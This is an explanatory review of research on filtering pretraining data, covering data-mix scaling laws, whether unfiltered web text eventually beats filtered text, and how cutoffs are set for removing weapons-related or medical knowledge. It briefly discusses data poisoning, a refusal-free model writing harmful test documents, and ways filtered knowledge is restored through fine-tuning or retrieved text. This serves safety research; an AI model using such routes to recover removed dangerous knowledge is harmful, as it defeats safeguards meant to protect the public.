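- *M* is the number of distinct tokens used from it
- *R* is the number of times the model sees them
- *K* is the total number of training tokens
- λ is how quickly the model absorbs text, which rises with its size

The part in brackets approaches 1 as *R* grows, so each extra pass adds less. It approaches 1 faster for larger models, so they gain less from many repeats. The model's loss falls as the total information from all the buckets rises.

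In the fitted law, each bucket's text is worth about 40% as much as the text in the bucket above. Unseen text from the third bucket is therefore worth about 16% as much as unseen text from the first. The third bucket's text becomes the better choice only after repetition has reduced the value of the first bucket's text by about 84%.

The table shows the mixes that the law predicts are best when the pool holds 500 billion tokens.

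| Model size | Training tokens | From the top 5% | From the next 15% | From the next 20% | Epochs of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 23% | 1% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 49% | 1% | 20 |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 44% | 0% | 7 |
| 7 billion | 500 billion | 50% | 49% | 1% | 10 |
| 7 billion | 800 billion | 44% | 43% | 13% | 14 |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 39% | 21% | 16 |

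The effective cutoff for the smaller model stays at about the top 20% even in the longest run. For the larger model, it loosens to about the top 40% somewhere between 500 and 800 billion training tokens.

The law predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters to within 0.15% on average. It was less good at ranking mixes. Across 25 new mixes for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.76, which is enough to reject poor mixes but not to choose between close ones. The team tested a predicted best mix at only one model size, 2.5 billion parameters, where it beat the standard mixes. Every mix left out the worst 20% of the text, so the study did not test training without a cutoff.

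### Training without a filter

Mohri and colleagues tested that extreme case. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the 240-trillion-token Common Crawl pool behind DCLM and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | Tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limits on repeated lines and phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
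| Minimum English score | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All the RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| Full DCLM pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

They then trained models of different sizes on different numbers of tokens, up to about 100 billion, and looked for the best result each dataset could give, however much computing power it took. The whole study used models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters and took more than 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s. The main measure was average loss on three other text collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a set of AI-written texts.

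The unfiltered pool gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. The smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the four looser filtered versions. But models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered versions, provided they trained for long enough. Larger models reached this point sooner.

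The full DCLM pipeline was at a disadvantage because its 14 million tokens are very few for a large model. But when Mohri and colleagues increased this to 100 million, more than RefinedWeb had, training on the unfiltered pool still gave better results if the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

Even the loosest of the five filters removes half the pool, so the experiment doesn't show that leaving the data unfiltered is better than filtering it very lightly. Removing only the worst 5% might beat both no filtering and the loosest filter tested.

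The researchers tested how much bad text a model can tolerate by adding two kinds of junk to the pool, random strings of letters and extra web pages with their words in random order. Both hurt small models. With a 330-million-parameter model, adding shuffled pages eventually improved results, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the pool. The researchers expected more training to let that version catch up. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Random strings contain no such information, but their harm also shrank as models grew.

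Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to process junk separately from useful text, while in a small model the two interfere. They expect false statements that look like good text to do more harm, and give a simple formula for when filtering them out helps. It assumes that a model answers a question according to the answers in similar training documents. If a share *P* of those documents has the right answer, the share after filtering is

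P / (P + (1 − P) × r)

where *r* is the fraction of wrong documents that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right ones that it keeps. Suppose a filter keeps 40% of wrong documents and 80% of right ones, so that *r* is 0.5. If half the documents were right to begin with, two thirds are right afterwards. If 90% were right, the share rises only to 95%. A very strict filter can also remove most of the right documents on a narrow subject. If that pushes *r* up to 2, the share falls from 90% to 82%.

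To estimate *P*, the researchers had a language model check web pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects. Most pages neither supported nor contradicted the right answer, but pages that supported it outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1. Filtering for accuracy would therefore help little in those subjects. The formula doesn't apply to safety filters, because it counts accurate instructions for making a weapon as good data.

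### From small samples to the whole web

A sample of 670 million tokens favours the unfiltered pool, because a large model soon uses up the filtered versions. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on larger pools. The table shows how much training on unfiltered text a model with 1 billion parameters needed to beat the best result it reached with RefinedWeb at any training length. The last column shows how many times a run of that length would go through the RefinedWeb text.

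| Pool | Epochs of unfiltered pool | Training tokens | Equivalent epochs of RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | About 1 | 0.7 billion | 8 |
| 2 billion tokens | About 3 | 6 billion | 23 |
| 10 billion tokens | About 10 | 100 billion | 77 |

The largest pool is 15 times the size of the smallest but needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer epochs. With an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text worked better than filtered text on the smallest pool, but the researchers predict that it never would on the largest.

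These results also fit Fang and colleagues' finding that more strictly filtered data worked better. Their runs ended after one epoch of the looser data, and at that point the stricter dataset was also ahead in Mohri and colleagues' two larger pools.

Mohri and colleagues then projected how much compute it would take for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text on the full 240-trillion-token pool. They made one projection assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and another assuming four epochs. Both came out near 10³⁰ operations.

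The agreement is not very reassuring, because the two projections describe very different models. A training run takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. At 600 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10³⁰ operations is enough to train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for 42 epochs on the pool. With four epochs, the same budget is enough to train a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

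The projection also goes far beyond the data. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested, and the budget is more than a billion times what the 1-billion-parameter model needed on that pool. Both fitted lines follow their points closely, but each line has at most five points, one per model size. Some of those points depend on estimates, because not every run continued until unfiltered text did better than filtered text.

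Conditions at full scale would differ too. A small random sample contains few duplicates, but the whole crawl contains many. The pool dates from before 2023, so it has little of the AI-generated text now on the web. All the models were dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. Mohri and colleagues warn that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may be less stable and need more careful data selection. If developers add synthetic text based on good documents, the supply of filtered data will last longer, and training on unfiltered text may need even more compute to produce a better model.

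Using loss as the main measure probably favours looser filters. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* showed that strict filtering can raise test accuracy while making loss worse. Similarly, Fang and colleagues found that the harm from repetition was clear in loss but harder to see in accuracy on 22 tasks. However, Mohri and colleagues also tested their models on three sets of questions and saw roughly the same trends as in the losses, though with much more noise.

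They also did not test whether the advantage persists after post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning done in those stages. In figures he published, three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

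Kaplan also states that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The budget that Mohri and colleagues project is at least 10,000 times larger. According to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's figure includes post-training, so the gap for pretraining alone is wider. The largest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Mohri and colleagues put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030, which is a tenth of what they project. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

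## How are cutoffs for dangerous knowledge set, and what do they change?

Developers filter out dangerous knowledge to make a model worse at one narrow subject without making it worse at anything else. Two teams have trained models from scratch to test this. Anthropic trained models at a series of cutoffs and chose one based on the results. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute chose a cutoff that removed about 5% of one dataset and tuned it very little. Both teams lowered their models' scores on a test of weapons-related knowledge with little loss elsewhere. It is much less clear how far this reduces the risk of misuse, or whether either cutoff is close to the best one.

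### The target and its neighbours

Both teams used WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that subject experts designed as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons-relevant knowledge. The biology part has 1,273 questions and the chemistry part has 408. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of an open coding model, describes WMDP as a test of dual-use conceptual knowledge, meaning knowledge that can be used for good or harm. Virology, for example, is useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers.

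Because of that overlap, a strict cutoff can also damage a model's knowledge of neighbouring sciences. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured this damage using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They ranked the documents in FineWeb-Edu by medical content, removed the highest-scoring documents, which contained 20% of all tokens, and trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on the rest. They then measured each model's loss, or how badly it predicted the right answers to test questions. In the largest model, filtering raised the loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on questions about biology (the closest neighbour) and 0.03 on questions from other subjects.

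### Anthropic's sweep of cutoffs

To build their filter for weapons-related text, Chen and colleagues tried six classification methods, which fall into five groups.

| Kind of classifier | How it judges a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | A small language model, trained on labelled harmful and harmless text, scores the document |
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, compares the document with a written definition of harmful content |
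| Holdout loss | Two language models predict the document, and it counts as harmful if the one specialised in harmful text does much better |
| fastText | A simple word-based classifier, trained on labelled text, scores the document |
| Name matching | A program measures how densely the document mentions names from a list |

The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of the same model without the usual refusals wrote harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. On this test set, the prompted classifier had the best F1 score, 0.96, and the fine-tuned one scored 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole pretraining dataset would have cost too much, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier instead.

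The team then trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. To put different tests on one scale, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the unfiltered model's ability the filtered model kept. For multiple-choice tests, the formula is

score = (accuracy with filtering − chance) / (accuracy without filtering − chance)

A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and a score of 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. For prose and computer code, the team used perplexity:

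score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

If filtering raises perplexity by 1%, this score falls to 0.99.

A safety-usefulness curve plots the score for dangerous knowledge against the score for a useful ability, with one point for each cutoff. If the filter were ideal, a stricter cutoff would lower the dangerous-knowledge score and leave the usefulness score at 1. In practice, the usefulness score also starts to fall past some cutoff, because the filter removes text that the useful ability depends on. A developer can use the curve to compare two classifiers over a range of cutoffs instead of at one arbitrary setting. The curve doesn't determine which cutoff to choose, because that depends on how much usefulness the developer would give up for safety, and a loss of 0.01 on the perplexity scale is not obviously equivalent to a loss of 0.01 on the accuracy scale.

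Chen and colleagues highlight the cutoff of 0.939. At that setting, the accuracy of a model they describe as medium-sized fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on WMDP. They call this a 33% reduction because they measure it from the 25% chance level:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model kept 67% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Its accuracy was 2.9 percentage points lower.

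Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions. One way to reconcile them is to assume that a model either has learned an answer or guesses at random. An accuracy of 33.7% then means that it has learned about 12% of the answers, and 30.8% means about 8%. The filter removed a substantial share of the knowledge, but there was little to remove.

A small starting lead also makes the percentage imprecise. Chen and colleagues report an uncertainty of ±0.4 points for both accuracies. If that is one standard error and the two errors are independent, the 33% reduction has a standard error of between 5 and 6 percentage points. The reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could easily be 25% or 40%.

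At the same cutoff, the team found no significant drop on any of its tests of harmless abilities, which covered prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. When the filter removed too much, chemistry and biology suffered most. Mathematics results were noisier, better at some cutoffs than without a filter and worse at others.

The team seems to have chosen 0.939 after seeing these results. That is a sensible way to choose a cutoff, but it probably overstates how well the cutoff works a little, because the best of several noisy results tends to be partly luck. Training a new pair of models at 0.939 would give a fairer estimate.

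### Why the classifier with the best F1 score made filtering worse

Chen and colleagues also tested two additions to the fine-tuned classifier. One was name matching, which flagged documents in parallel with the classifier but brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents that mention the listed names.

The other was the prompted classifier, used as the second step of a two-step filter. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data. This was surprising because the prompted classifier had the best F1 score, so the two-step filter should have worked at least as well as the fine-tuned classifier alone.

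In a two-step filter, the second classifier normally checks the documents the first one flagged, and the filter removes only those that both flag. Adding a step can therefore raise precision but not recall. If the first classifier flags 95 of 100 harmful documents and the second flags 95% of those, the filter still removes about 90, which should be plenty to lower the WMDP score. If the effect disappears, the second classifier must have failed to flag a large share of the documents from which the model learned its WMDP answers.

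Chen and colleagues' main explanation is that the synthetic test documents differed from real pretraining data. The classifiers had to distinguish a chatbot's answers to WMDP questions from its answers to MMLU questions. A web page that mixes history, ordinary chemistry and a few hazardous details is harder to classify, and the test set had nothing like it. They also suggest that harm is too nuanced to define in a short prompt, and that a classifier learns it better from labelled examples.

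The slight rise above the unfiltered score could be noise, as could a slight drop below it. Each accuracy has an error of ±0.4 points, which gives a score of 1 a standard error of about 0.07.

The F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.94 were close, and they measured performance on the wrong kind of document. The team instead based its decision on the results of training models on the filtered data, and chose to use only the fine-tuned classifier.

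### Deep Ignorance: two pipelines

O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, then annealed them on 50 billion tokens, half of which were more web text and the rest academic writing, encyclopedia articles and instruction-style text. They included a lot of science so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP and a filter would have something to remove. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full set of biology questions, about three times as far above guessing as Anthropic's model.

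The rule of two blocked terms marked 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents as suspect. The strict pipeline removes all of them. The looser one also removes every suspect pretraining document, but it removes only the suspect annealing documents that a classifier scores above 0.0105. This cutoff removed 4.96% of annealing documents, a little over half of the suspects. A cutoff of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%.

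The classifier scores long documents in chunks, and a single chunk above the cutoff removes the whole document. Long documents therefore have more chances to be removed, as they do with the blocklist.

O'Brien and colleagues tested all four combinations of the two methods across the two stages. In the table, "classifier" means the classifier rechecked the suspect documents, with a cutoff of 0.0105. All figures are percentages.

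| Pretraining data | Annealing data | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strict) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Classifier (looser) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Classifier | Classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

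The multiple-choice column leaves out questions that other models could answer without the question text. In the cloze version, the researchers don't show the model the four options together. They measure the probability it assigns to each answer separately and count the most probable one as its choice. Guessing scores about 25% on both.

On Anthropic's scale, each of the four filters removed between 35% and 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the multiple-choice questions, and at least 84% of it on the cloze questions. This difference may mean that the filtered models can still eliminate unlikely options but can't recall the answers.

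The table is less helpful for choosing between the filters. The strict pipeline did best on the cloze questions, and the looser one did best on the multiple-choice questions. But the two pipelines are only 1.4 points apart on the 868 multiple-choice questions, and the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points. On the full set of 1,273 questions, the order reverses, with 39.9% for the strict pipeline and 41.2% for the looser one. Each row also appears to come from a single training run.

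The harm to general ability is clearer. The strict pipeline lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the looser one lowered it by 0.1. The only other pipeline that used the blocklist alone for annealing lowered it by 1.8 points. Biology and medicine make up about a ninth of MMLU's questions, so if the strict pipeline's loss were confined to them, accuracy there would have had to fall by about 15 points. The strict filter therefore either badly hurt performance in ordinary biology and medicine or also slightly hurt it in other subjects.

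In the looser pipeline, the team replaced the annealing documents it removed with suspect documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. This replacement may have contributed as much to the pipeline's better MMLU score as the milder filter did.

Nearly all of the looser pipeline's gain over the unfiltered model in the last column's average comes from LAMBADA, a test of finishing passages from novels, where accuracy rose from 47.1% without a filter to 54.1%. The paper elsewhere reports a LAMBADA score of 51.9% for what appears to be the same unfiltered model, so this test seems too unstable to support the comparison. Without LAMBADA, the averages are 59.0 for the unfiltered model, 58.3 for the strict pipeline and 59.2 for the looser one.

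### The missing comparison

The table compares pipelines, but no two of them differ only in the classifier's cutoff. O'Brien and colleagues did train a model that would allow this comparison. It uses the classifier at both stages with a cutoff of 0.5, and is otherwise the same as the model in the fourth row, which has a cutoff of 0.0105. However, they mark the results for the 0.5 version as "Not Included" in their list of released models.

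The paper therefore offers no evidence that a cutoff of 0.0105 works better than one of 0.5. Anyone can compare them by downloading the two models and running WMDP on them, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train them. If the model filtered at 0.5 scored as low as the other, the team could have kept nearly 3% more of the annealing documents without making the model less safe. If it scored much higher, that would be the best available evidence for a very strict cutoff.

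### Four ways to justify a cutoff

Chen and colleagues justify their cutoff by its results. They trained models at several cutoffs and highlighted one that lowered the WMDP score without measurable harm elsewhere. They add that a developer with different needs could choose a different one.

O'Brien and colleagues chose their cutoff to err on the side of removing too much, because they considered missing a dangerous document worse than removing a harmless one. They also avoided tuning the cutoff, to reduce the risk of overfitting (choosing a setting that works well only in their own experiment). On EleutherAI's blog, they say they were surprised that removing around 10% of the data did so little damage, and conclude that "underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering".

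A cutoff chosen from a safety-usefulness curve may suit only the particular tests used to plot it, but one chosen without a curve may be far from the best. Computing power is part of the reason some cutoffs are chosen without a curve, since every point on the curve needs its own trained model. One training run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 15,600 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, whereas filtering took less than 1% of the computing power they used for training.

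A third approach is to choose the cutoff that reaches a target recall on labelled documents, which requires no extra training runs. Glarou and Jaggi's medical classifier has its best F1 score, 0.78, at a cutoff that would leave 15% of medical documents in the training data. They judged that too many, citing earlier research in which a filter lost much of its effect when even a few target documents got through. Their stricter cutoff catches 99% of medical documents, but its precision is 0.45, so more than half of what it removes isn't medical.

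Glarou and Jaggi needed a second cutoff on the same classifier because their method both removes medical text and periodically trains the model to get worse at predicting some of it. A false alarm does more harm in this training than in filtering, because the model unlearns something useful instead of just missing it. They therefore used only documents that scored at least 0.75, which gave a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.51.

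| Purpose | Precision | Recall | Worse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove documents from training | 0.45 | 0.99 | Missing a medical document |
| Train the model against documents | 0.94 | 0.51 | Including a harmless document |

The fourth approach is to choose the cutoff with the best F1 score. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a study of removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, uses this cutoff by default for its filter. This approach is easy to defend as neutral, but it gives no extra weight to missed documents.

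However a developer sets the cutoff, it applies to every user of the finished model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post about research with the company AE Studio, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. A vetted biosecurity laboratory might need virology knowledge that other users should not have, and a developer that relies on filtering would have to train a second model to provide it.

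An alternative to filtering, called GRAM, gives a model a separate module for each dual-use subject. Virology text in the training data, for example, updates only the virology module, which the developer can later delete or leave in. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic has not used the method in its Claude models. GRAM would reduce the downside of a strict cutoff, since trusted users could have a model that keeps the affected knowledge, but a developer would still have to decide which documents count as virology. Some dangerous knowledge may also be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither method can separate them.

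### From WMDP scores to misuse risk

WMDP tests factual knowledge, but making a weapon also takes practical skill, equipment and the ability to carry out a long series of steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not measure dangerous capability directly. A low score is reassuring only if a lack of factual knowledge is what would stop an attacker.

Some questions don't measure factual knowledge well. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They also gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, nearly a third. The researchers dropped those questions and used the remaining 868 for their multiple-choice results.

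The dropped questions still depended partly on knowledge. The unfiltered model got 73% of them right, compared with 57% for the model trained on the looser pipeline's data and 49% for the one trained on the strict pipeline's. If a trick such as picking the longest answer were enough to answer them, removing biology papers from the training data should have made little difference.

Anthropic's results need a different caution, because its unfiltered model didn't know much about the subject. It scored 33.7%, well below what the longest-answer trick achieves on the biology questions, so it evidently wasn't exploiting that trick much either. Far more capable models are freely available. The four open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* score between 78% and 86% on the biology part. If a filter removed a third of the lead that a model scoring 86% has over guessing, the model would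 still score about 66%, higher than any model in either filtering experiment. The proportion might also change with scale. A stronger model may work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data, or it may lose more because it would otherwise have learned more.

The two filters also differ in how closely they match the test. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist, and much of their classifier's training set, from the same collection of papers that WMDP's questions were based on. They had a language model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles so that the classifier would recognize the material in other forms, but the filter still targets almost exactly what the test measures. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a developer with labelled examples of a body of knowledge can keep most of it out of a model, but weaker evidence about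 dangerous material that nobody has labelled.

Anthropic's fine-tuned classifier learned from examples of a broader definition of harmful content, so WMDP is a more independent test of it. This and the weaker model may partly explain the smaller reduction. O'Brien has described the two teams' results as similar, but they differ in size, though not in direction.

Neither score determines which documents ought to count as dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues say in the first version of their paper that they took WMDP as the target and did not try to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge. A developer of a real product would have to draw that line before labelling any examples, and moving it could change what the filter removes as much as moving the cutoff does.

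A filter also affects only what a model learns in training. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, their filtered model did little better than guessing, but with the relevant abstract in the prompt, it did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. A model that can search the web may therefore recover much of what a strict cutoff removed, although the researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model.

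Filtering also made the missing knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning than safeguards added after training did. But O'Brien and colleagues don't expect filtering to stop someone with enough good data from restoring it.

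## Can a stricter cutoff make up for a weak classifier?

A stricter cutoff can only partly make up for a weak classifier. It lets the classifier catch more of the target text, and a large model may still learn other subjects well from what is left. But it also removes more useful text, and when two classifiers remove the same amount, the better one still filters more effectively.

Most of the evidence comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, in which Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Like Glarou and Jaggi, they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, because models this small learn too little about those subjects to test the effect of filtering. They filtered whole documents, as Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues had done, and also single tokens.

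### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If a farming page has one paragraph on food poisoning, a document filter must either remove the whole page or keep the medical text. A token filter scores each token separately and filters only the medical ones. It uses the words on both sides of a token to score it, because "virus" could refer to a disease or a computer program.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of handling a flagged token. With loss masking, the model reads the token as context but isn't trained to predict it. This keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about the medical words it reads. Removal prevents that by also replacing the token with a placeholder, which leaves gaps in the text.

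To get labels for single tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features, many of which match a recognisable topic. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count. Running the autoencoder on the whole dataset would have taken too much compute, so they trained a smaller classifier to imitate its labels.

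### What the best F1 score assumes

By default, Rathi and Radford set the cutoff that gave the highest F1 score, as a fair balance between precision and recall. That choice puts a price on each kind of mistake. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × medical tokens flagged / (all tokens flagged + all medical tokens)

Suppose a developer could flag one more token, which has probability *p* of being medical. Flagging it adds an average of 2*p* to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1. The best cutoff is therefore a probability equal to half the best possible F1.

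The token classifier's F1 was 0.894, which puts the cutoff at a probability of about 0.45. That cutoff is right if missing one medical token is as bad as losing 1.2 harmless ones. For a weaker classifier with a best F1 of 0.4, the cutoff would be 0.2, and missing one medical token would count as much as losing four harmless ones. This ratio depends on how good the classifier is, not on how dangerous the text is.

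### A higher F1 score and a worse filter

The document classifier had a higher F1 than the token classifier (0.941 compared with 0.894) but was a much weaker filter, because the two scores measure different tasks. The document classifier was good at recognising documents about medicine, but only about half the tokens in the documents it flagged were medical. Its token-level precision was therefore about 50%, so its token-level F1 would be at most 0.67 even if it caught every medical token.

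The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but 37% of all documents were more than a tenth medical text, so at least 19% passed the filter despite being over that level. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical text.

Rathi and Radford used each filter to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained models with 521 million parameters on the filtered data. They measured loss on medical papers and on biology papers, because biology was the closest subject they wanted to keep. At the same loss on medicine, the token-filtered models had lower loss on biology, because a document filter has to discard more non-medical text to remove the same amount of medical text.

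### How much medicine the models lost

Both kinds of filter had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford measure the effect as a slowdown, which is how many times more compute a filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal.

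These figures can be converted to model sizes, because the training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters and compute therefore grew with the square of model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model was about as good on medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million, and the token-filtered model was about as good as an unfiltered one with 22 million.

The 7,000 figure is probably less reliable than the 30. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, so a match at 22 million seems to require extrapolating the curve below that size. The test text also gave token filtering an advantage, because Rathi and Radford had used the same labelling method to remove non-medical tokens from it.

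Their other tests support the same conclusion, though. Filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On one of those sets and on the medical part of MMLU, token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did. Token filtering also lowered biology scores slightly but didn't change scores in other subjects. The models also answered health questions in their own words, and one answered that adults get botulism from bullying, peer pressure and social media. Token filtering made correct answers to these questions about 10 times rarer according to the paper's text, or up to 20 times rarer according to a caption.

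Glarou and Jaggi later compared their document filter with token filtering in models with about 1 billion parameters, using each to remove 20% of tokens. Token filtering raised the loss by 3.04 on medical questions and 1.01 on biology questions, roughly 2.4 and 2.3 times as much as document filtering did. Token filtering therefore had a stronger effect at this cutoff but was hardly more selective. A document filter strict enough to raise the medical loss as much might have raised the biology loss more than token filtering did, but they did not train a model of this size with such a filter.

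### Wrong labels and very strict cutoffs

Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's decisions at random to see how much labelling errors matter. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping one decision in ten raises that to 19%, rather than 21%, because some flips correct a mistake. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though beyond a certain point further errors made less difference.

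One argument is that a very strict cutoff can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough. Suppose a pool has 1 billion tokens, 100 million of them medical, and a developer tries two cutoffs with a weak classifier.

| | Looser cutoff | Stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens flagged | 80% | 99% |
| Other tokens flagged | 2% | 30% |
| Medical tokens left | 20 million | 1 million |
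| Other tokens left | 882 million | 630 million |

The stricter cutoff leaves a twentieth as much medical text as the looser one, but more than two thirds as much of everything else (630 million tokens instead of 882 million). A large model needs fewer examples to learn a subject than a small one does, so it may do nearly as well on the other subjects with the smaller amount.

Rathi and Radford used loss masking to test a range of cutoffs on models with up to 521 million parameters. As the models grew, those trained with stricter cutoffs came closer to the goal of having little medical knowledge but extensive knowledge of other subjects. However, stricter cutoffs also worsened performance on all types of text, including non-medical text.

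However, they varied the cutoff on their best classifier, so the experiment does not directly test whether a stricter cutoff can make up for a weak one. In a more relevant experiment, they took classifiers with F1 scores from 0.812 to 0.894, set each cutoff to remove exactly 20% of tokens, and trained models on the results. The better classifiers still made better filters. A weak classifier that removed 40% of tokens might match a strong one that removed 20%, but they did not test this, and it would mean losing twice as much text.

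Improving the classifier may be easier. Rathi and Radford trained a large token classifier on labels from a much smaller, weaker one, and the large one became more accurate than the small one. The same approach failed for document classifiers. They also trained token classifiers on labels for whole documents or sentences, which are much easier to collect. The resulting filters were only slightly worse, although the gap widened as models grew.

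### Do larger models need better classifiers?

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reach a less hopeful conclusion about scale. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The filter lost much of its effect when it missed even a small share of the Spanish stories, a result Glarou and Jaggi cite in defence of their strict cutoff. Shilov and colleagues also cite research on data poisoning, in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed about the same as models grew. If that holds for knowledge too, larger models need more accurate classifiers to get the same protection.

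Both arguments start from the fact that large models learn a lot from little text. Rathi and Radford argue that a model can therefore recover from losing the useful text that a strict cutoff removes, while Shilov and colleagues argue that it can also learn from the harmful text that the filter misses. Which effect is larger depends on how much of each kind of text the filter leaves. Rathi and Radford found that filtering kept becoming more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they accept that the trend might reverse in a sufficiently large model.

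Shilov and colleagues also tested strictness by removing whole subjects from Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while their strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. In 254-million-parameter models, the strict filter removed more knowledge of biology but gave a worse trade-off between forgetting biology and keeping the neighbouring subjects. It was also only slightly harder to undo, as restoring the lost biology by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 million after the weak filter.

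A filter that misses half its target has very little effect. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind GRAM, left half of its training data unlabelled, so the filter kept any dual-use text in that half. On the subjects the filter was meant to remove, the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. With GRAM, the figure fell to 60%, because its modules also absorbed much of what the model learned from the unlabelled text.

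### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Filtering could make a model harder to control, because a model trained without text on a subject might fail to identify the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford checked this by training their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then testing them on new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did worst, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. In a second version, the models learned to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence. The document-filtered model then did somewhat better, but token removal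 still gave the best results.

Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easy to learn here because the model only has to notice words it was never trained on. This would also explain why their small token-filtered models could tell medical text from other text but were much worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. If a filter had removed all of virology, a developer might therefore struggle to teach the model to answer questions about vaccines while refusing questions about making a virus more contagious.

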